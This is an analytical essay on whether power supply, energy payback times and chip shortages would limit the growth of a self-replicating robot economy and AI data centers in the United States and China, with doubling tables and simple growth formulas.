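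For the later robot economy, the scenario relies partly on special economic zones, where governments remove most of the rules that slow construction. Such zones could eliminate much of the wait for permits and land, but they would not increase the supply of turbine blades or transformers. Some readers objected that the scenario doesn't explain how anyone would build enough generating capacity in time. Others doubted that robots would be reliable enough by then to build power plants without a further breakthrough in robotics.

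Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that sceptics expect the transition to take decades. They think it will be slowed by limits on AI progress, such as a shortage of computing power, and limits on automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build factories. Alexander answers the point about computing power by noting that better algorithms have accounted for about half of AI scaling since 2020. Electricity use is harder to reduce, because a new algorithm can run on existing chips the day it is finished, but halving a factory's electricity use usually means replacing its machines.

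Most people who name electricity as the main limit have data centers in mind. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think-tank CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity is the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Goldman Sachs, quoted by Fortune (2025), blames the grid's decade-long development cycles. These arguments would apply even more strongly to a robot economy, which would eventually need far more power than AI does. But they are about a grid that people still plan and build.

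### Doubling from one gigawatt

Suppose a group of robots and factories uses 1 GW and doubles every year. In year n it needs this much additional power:

power added in year n = starting power × 2^(n−1)

One gigawatt would supply about 91,000 robots and their factories. The table gives the power added each year, starting from 1 GW and from 10 GW.

| Year | Added, from 1 GW | Total at year's end, from 1 GW | Added, from 10 GW |
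|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 GW | 2 GW | 10 GW |
| 4 | 8 GW | 16 GW | 80 GW |
| 5 | 16 GW | 32 GW | 160 GW |
| 7 | 64 GW | 128 GW | 640 GW |
| 8 | 128 GW | 256 GW | 1,280 GW |
| 10 | 512 GW | 1,024 GW | 5,120 GW |

The world's gas turbine factories make about 67 GW of capacity a year, enough to supply an average of 60 GW. The plants that China added in 2025 should produce an average of 118 GW. Starting from 1 GW, the robot economy would need to add more power than a year's output of turbines could supply in year 7, and more than China added in 2025 in year 8. In year 10 it would need to add about as much as the United States now generates.

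Starting from 10 GW, the robot economy would pass the same points in years 4 and 5. A tenfold difference in starting size moves the limit by only about 3.3 years, because an economy that doubles every year grows tenfold in that time. Similarly, if other customers kept nine-tenths of the equipment, an economy starting from 1 GW would run short about three years earlier.

The world's total amount of power equipment need not limit the robots for the first several years. China's electricity demand already grows each year by more than Germany's entire consumption, according to the analyst David Fishman in Fortune. Germany uses roughly 500 TWh a year, an average of 57 GW, so China's grid already absorbs about as much growth each year as the robot economy would need in year 7.

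Paying for equipment years ahead would still be difficult. With a three-year lead time, an economy using 8 GW at the start of year 4 would have to order the 64 GW for year 7, which would cost about $420 billion at solar prices. At the American average, factories using 8 GW add about $180 billion of value a year. The owners would therefore need a lot of outside money, and lenders would have to believe that the doubling would continue.

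Equipment makers would also expand in the meantime. If their output grows by a fraction g each year, the year when they can just meet demand is:

n = 1 + ln(first-year supply ÷ starting power) ÷ ln(2 ÷ (1 + g))

If turbine makers' output grew by the 11 percent they plan, it would be enough for year 7 but fall just short in year 8, so the expansion would delay the shortage by only one year. But if the supply of new power started at China's 118 GW and grew by 35 percent a year, as China's solar capacity did in 2025, it would keep up with demand until year 13, when the robot economy would be using more than twice as much electricity as the whole world does today.

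Once robots outgrew the power supply, they would multiply more slowly, at a pace set by the equipment makers. If supply grew by 35 percent a year, the robot economy would eventually double about every 2.3 years. This limit assumes that equipment makers are a separate industry, but robots able to build other factories could presumably build solar and transformer factories too.

### When robots build their own power supply

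If robots also make the power equipment, some of the electricity it generates has to go into building more power plants. How fast the supply can grow then depends on three quantities: the share of electricity spent on making power equipment (s), the delay in years between spending that electricity and getting power from the new plant (d), and the energy payback time (E), which is how long a plant must run to produce the energy used to make it.

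A 10 GW economy that spends 20 percent of its electricity this way uses 2 GW to make power equipment. If the payback time is one year, a year of that effort makes 2 GW of new supply. It starts working only after the delay, so:

annual growth in supply now = (s ÷ E) × supply d years ago

If supply grows steadily at a continuous rate r, it was smaller d years ago by a factor of e^(rd), where e is about 2.718. Substituting this gives:

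r × e^(rd) = s ÷ E

doubling time = 0.69 ÷ r

The table shows the doubling times for an energy payback time of one year.

| Construction delay | 100% reinvested | 50% reinvested | 20% reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 years | 1.4 years | 3.5 years |
| 1 year | 1.2 years | 2.0 years | 4.1 years |
| 2 years | 1.6 years | 2.4 years | 4.7 years |
| 5 years | 2.6 years | 3.6 years | 6.1 years |

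An economy that reinvested all its electricity would have none left for making robots, so the 100 percent column gives only a lower bound on the doubling time. Even in that column, supply takes more than a year to double with a one-year delay. Cutting the delay from five years to one more than halves the doubling time there, but shortens it by only a third when the economy reinvests 20 percent of its electricity. A delay slows growth most when growth would otherwise be fast, because the economy expands more before each plant is finished.

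A robot economy can double every year only if s ÷ E equals 0.69 × 2^d, where s is the share of electricity used to build power equipment, E is the number of years the equipment takes to generate the energy used to build it (its payback time), and d is the construction delay in years. Even if all the electricity goes into power equipment, the payback time must be less than nine months with a one-year delay and about 16 days with a five-year delay. The economy would double five times during a five-year delay, so a plant as large as the entire power supply when construction began would provide only 1/32 of the power needed when it was finished.

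#### How long the energy payback time is

Solar panels in a sunny place usually take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, though estimates vary with the method, and batteries lengthen that time. The electricity needed to build a solar plant with batteries can be roughly estimated from its price, which is $6.6 billion for a plant that supplies 1 GW around the clock. At the American average of 0.39 kWh of industrial electricity per dollar of value added, building it would take about 2.6 TWh, or 3.5 months of its output. At the world average of 0.75 kWh, it would take 5 TWh, or nearly seven months of output.

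These figures leave out fuel, which supplies about three-quarters of industry's energy. If electricity replaced all of that fuel, the payback time would be 1.2 to 2.3 years. One year is therefore a reasonable middle value, and 0.3 years is plausible for an economy that keeps burning coal and gas for heat.

The share an economy would reinvest is harder to estimate. Power equipment accounts for $73,000 of the $488,000 in capital that each new robot needs, or about 15 percent. If electricity use is proportional to spending, the share reinvested would also be about 15 percent. Only the ratio of the share, s, to the payback time, E, matters, so 15 percent with a payback time of 0.3 years gives the same result as 50 percent with a payback time of one year. The middle column of the table then applies, and power supply doubles in two years if the delay is one year, or in 3.6 years if the delay is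 five years.

Two years is close to the 2.4 years that Forethought's factory method gives when it includes power equipment but not the adjustment for better management. To double power supply every year with the same payback time and a one-year delay, the economy would have to use about 42 percent of its electricity to make power equipment. That would leave much less for making robots and factories, unless AI found ways to make panels and batteries with less energy.

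#### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats energy as the only scarce input. Even with ample electricity, a real buildout could be delayed by waits for nickel castings, electrical steel or permission to use land. It would also need transformers and factories to make the equipment, and a payback calculation can easily omit the energy that goes into those factories. A gas plant also needs fuel for as long as it runs.

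In other ways the formula is too pessimistic. It assumes that builders spend all the energy at the beginning and get none back until the end, but a solar farm can start generating power from its first rows while crews install the rest.

More importantly, it leaves out the electricity the world already generates. Suppose a robot economy could buy 1 percent of world electricity, an average of 36 GW, and use it to make power equipment. With a payback time of one year, that would be enough to build 36 GW of new supply every year, more than an economy starting from 1 GW would need in year 6. Energy payback therefore can't limit growth in the early years. It matters only once the robot economy is so large that outside electricity no longer helps much.

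Long delays in power supply would be a problem for a robot economy from the start. Today, expanding an equipment industry and putting its products to use might take about five years in total, though a well-organised solar developer with a cleared site and equipment from existing factories might need only one year.

#### Growth after the first few doublings

Forethought expects growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make, and guesses that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. Power equipment might not improve as quickly. In the studies Forethought collects, costs halve after about three doublings of production in the economy as a whole, compared with two to ten in energy industries.

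After ten doublings of production, the $415,000 of factory equipment per robot would cost about $41,000 if its cost fell at the economy-wide rate. The $73,000 of power equipment would cost about $2,300 at the fastest rate for energy industries and $36,000 at the slowest. Power's share of the total cost could therefore fall to 5 percent or rise to nearly half. The slow case may be more likely, because the power industry starts out much larger than the robot industry, so its production would double fewer times. Forethought acknowledges that any equipment that improved unusually slowly could hold back the rest.

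Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, discusses the case for weekly doubling times. The research note bases a similar upper limit on fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days. By the formula above, power supply could double every week only if its energy payback time were under ten days, even with no construction delay and all electricity reinvested. Today's solar plants have energy payback times at least ten times that long. Faster construction alone would therefore not allow weekly doublings, which would require a completely different kind of power equipment, perhaps very thin panels assembled by microscopic machines.

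Sunlight would set a much more distant limit. Forethought calculates that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could run 100 trillion robots at 100 watts each, about the power a human body uses. At 11 kW per robot, including the power used by factories, the same sunlight would support about 900 billion robots, before any losses in converting it to electricity. That is 9,000 times as many as 100 million robots, which would need almost a third of the electricity the world generates today.

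### Power for American AI

AI data centers are the best current test of whether power can keep up with an industry that doubles every year. The growth in their power capacity during 2026 is roughly equal to the growth in year 6 of the sequence that starts from 1 GW, when demand rises from 32 to 64 GW.

Epoch AI has become more optimistic about power. In 2024, its *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* found that power was likely to be the first constraint on the largest AI training runs, followed by chip manufacturing. In December 2025, its researchers Ho, Edelman, You and Denain argued that power was less of a bottleneck for American AI than most people thought.

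Ostrovsky, also at Epoch AI, wrote in July 2026 that American power supply would "probably" keep up with data centers. Electricity costs little compared with chips, so companies willing to buy the chips can also pay for unusual ways of powering them, as xAI did in Memphis. Ostrovsky also points out that US power generation stayed flat for decades because demand did. Real electricity prices barely changed, so the flat generation is not evidence that the country could not build more.

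Recent experience supports much of this. According to Epoch AI, the record for power capacity at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is faster than the robot economy grows in the calculation, although a record for one site is weak evidence about national supply.

CSIS and Epoch AI disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Power shortages can delay individual data centers, as they did the empty buildings in Santa Clara, while the industry as a whole keeps doubling. But the industry has met part of its demand with spare capacity on existing grids, which it can use only once. Another doubling would add roughly 60 GW in a year, about as much as all the world's new gas turbines could supply. If AI power capacity doubles again in 2027 without long delays, the optimistic view will look much stronger.

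The argument from cost also applies to most robot factories, since power equipment costs only about a sixth as much as the factories it would serve. Robot factories could also start out on many separate sites, which makes them easier to supply in one respect than a large AI training run. The largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW, and Ostrovsky notes that a single training run may need 10 GW by the end of the decade, which would force AI companies to link several sites.

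Paying more than other buyers for power equipment helps a robot economy less as it grows. Once the economy needs more equipment than the whole world produces, outbidding other buyers can't meet its needs, and its money helps only if it builds more equipment factories.

### Chips as the scarcer input in China

China shows what happens when an industry has plenty of power but lacks something else. Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025), from a Stanford research group, expresses the idea as a minimum:

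usable AI computing = the smaller of (what the power supply can run, what the chip supply provides)

The Stanford group considers the United States short of power. It considers China short of chips, because American and allied export controls restrict Chinese access to advanced chips and the tools for making them.

Elon Musk predicted in January 2026 that China would surpass every other country in AI computing because it can expand its power supply quickly. According to investingLive, he argued that electricity was replacing chips as the main constraint. *Power Divide*, a blog post on the AI race, makes a similar case, noting that China has added more generating capacity since 2021 than the United States has built in its entire history.

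The evidence so far suggests that power supply would not be the limit. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, to measure its rooftop cooling equipment and estimate how much power its computers could use. They then inferred from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. They estimate that the site has 286 MW of capacity for computers, but that its working chips provide only as much computing as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000). Even the top of that range would be far below Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has about 14 times as much computing as the central estimate.

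The chip shortage extends well beyond one site. According to Somala and Bye's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026), Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia because it makes fewer chips and each one performs less well. Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War* argues that China is building enough power capacity to use electricity as a substitute for better chips. Cheap electricity can compensate for energy-inefficient chips, but it can't solve a shortage of them.

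Chip supply could also limit a robot economy in China before power does. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, according to Cottier and Bye. Each performs about 30 percent as well as Nvidia's B200, a top-end chip that draws roughly 1 kW. If one B200 could direct five robots, as the middle estimate for off-board computing assumes, the Huawei chips could together direct about 1.4 million robots. The power plants China added in 2025 could supply nearly 11 million robots and their factories.

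This comparison leaves out Huawei's other chips and the Nvidia chips already in China. It also depends heavily on how much computing a robot needs. If robots could run on simple built-in chips, which Chinese factories can make in large numbers, they would largely avoid the shortage, and China's rapid expansion of its power supply would be a major advantage.
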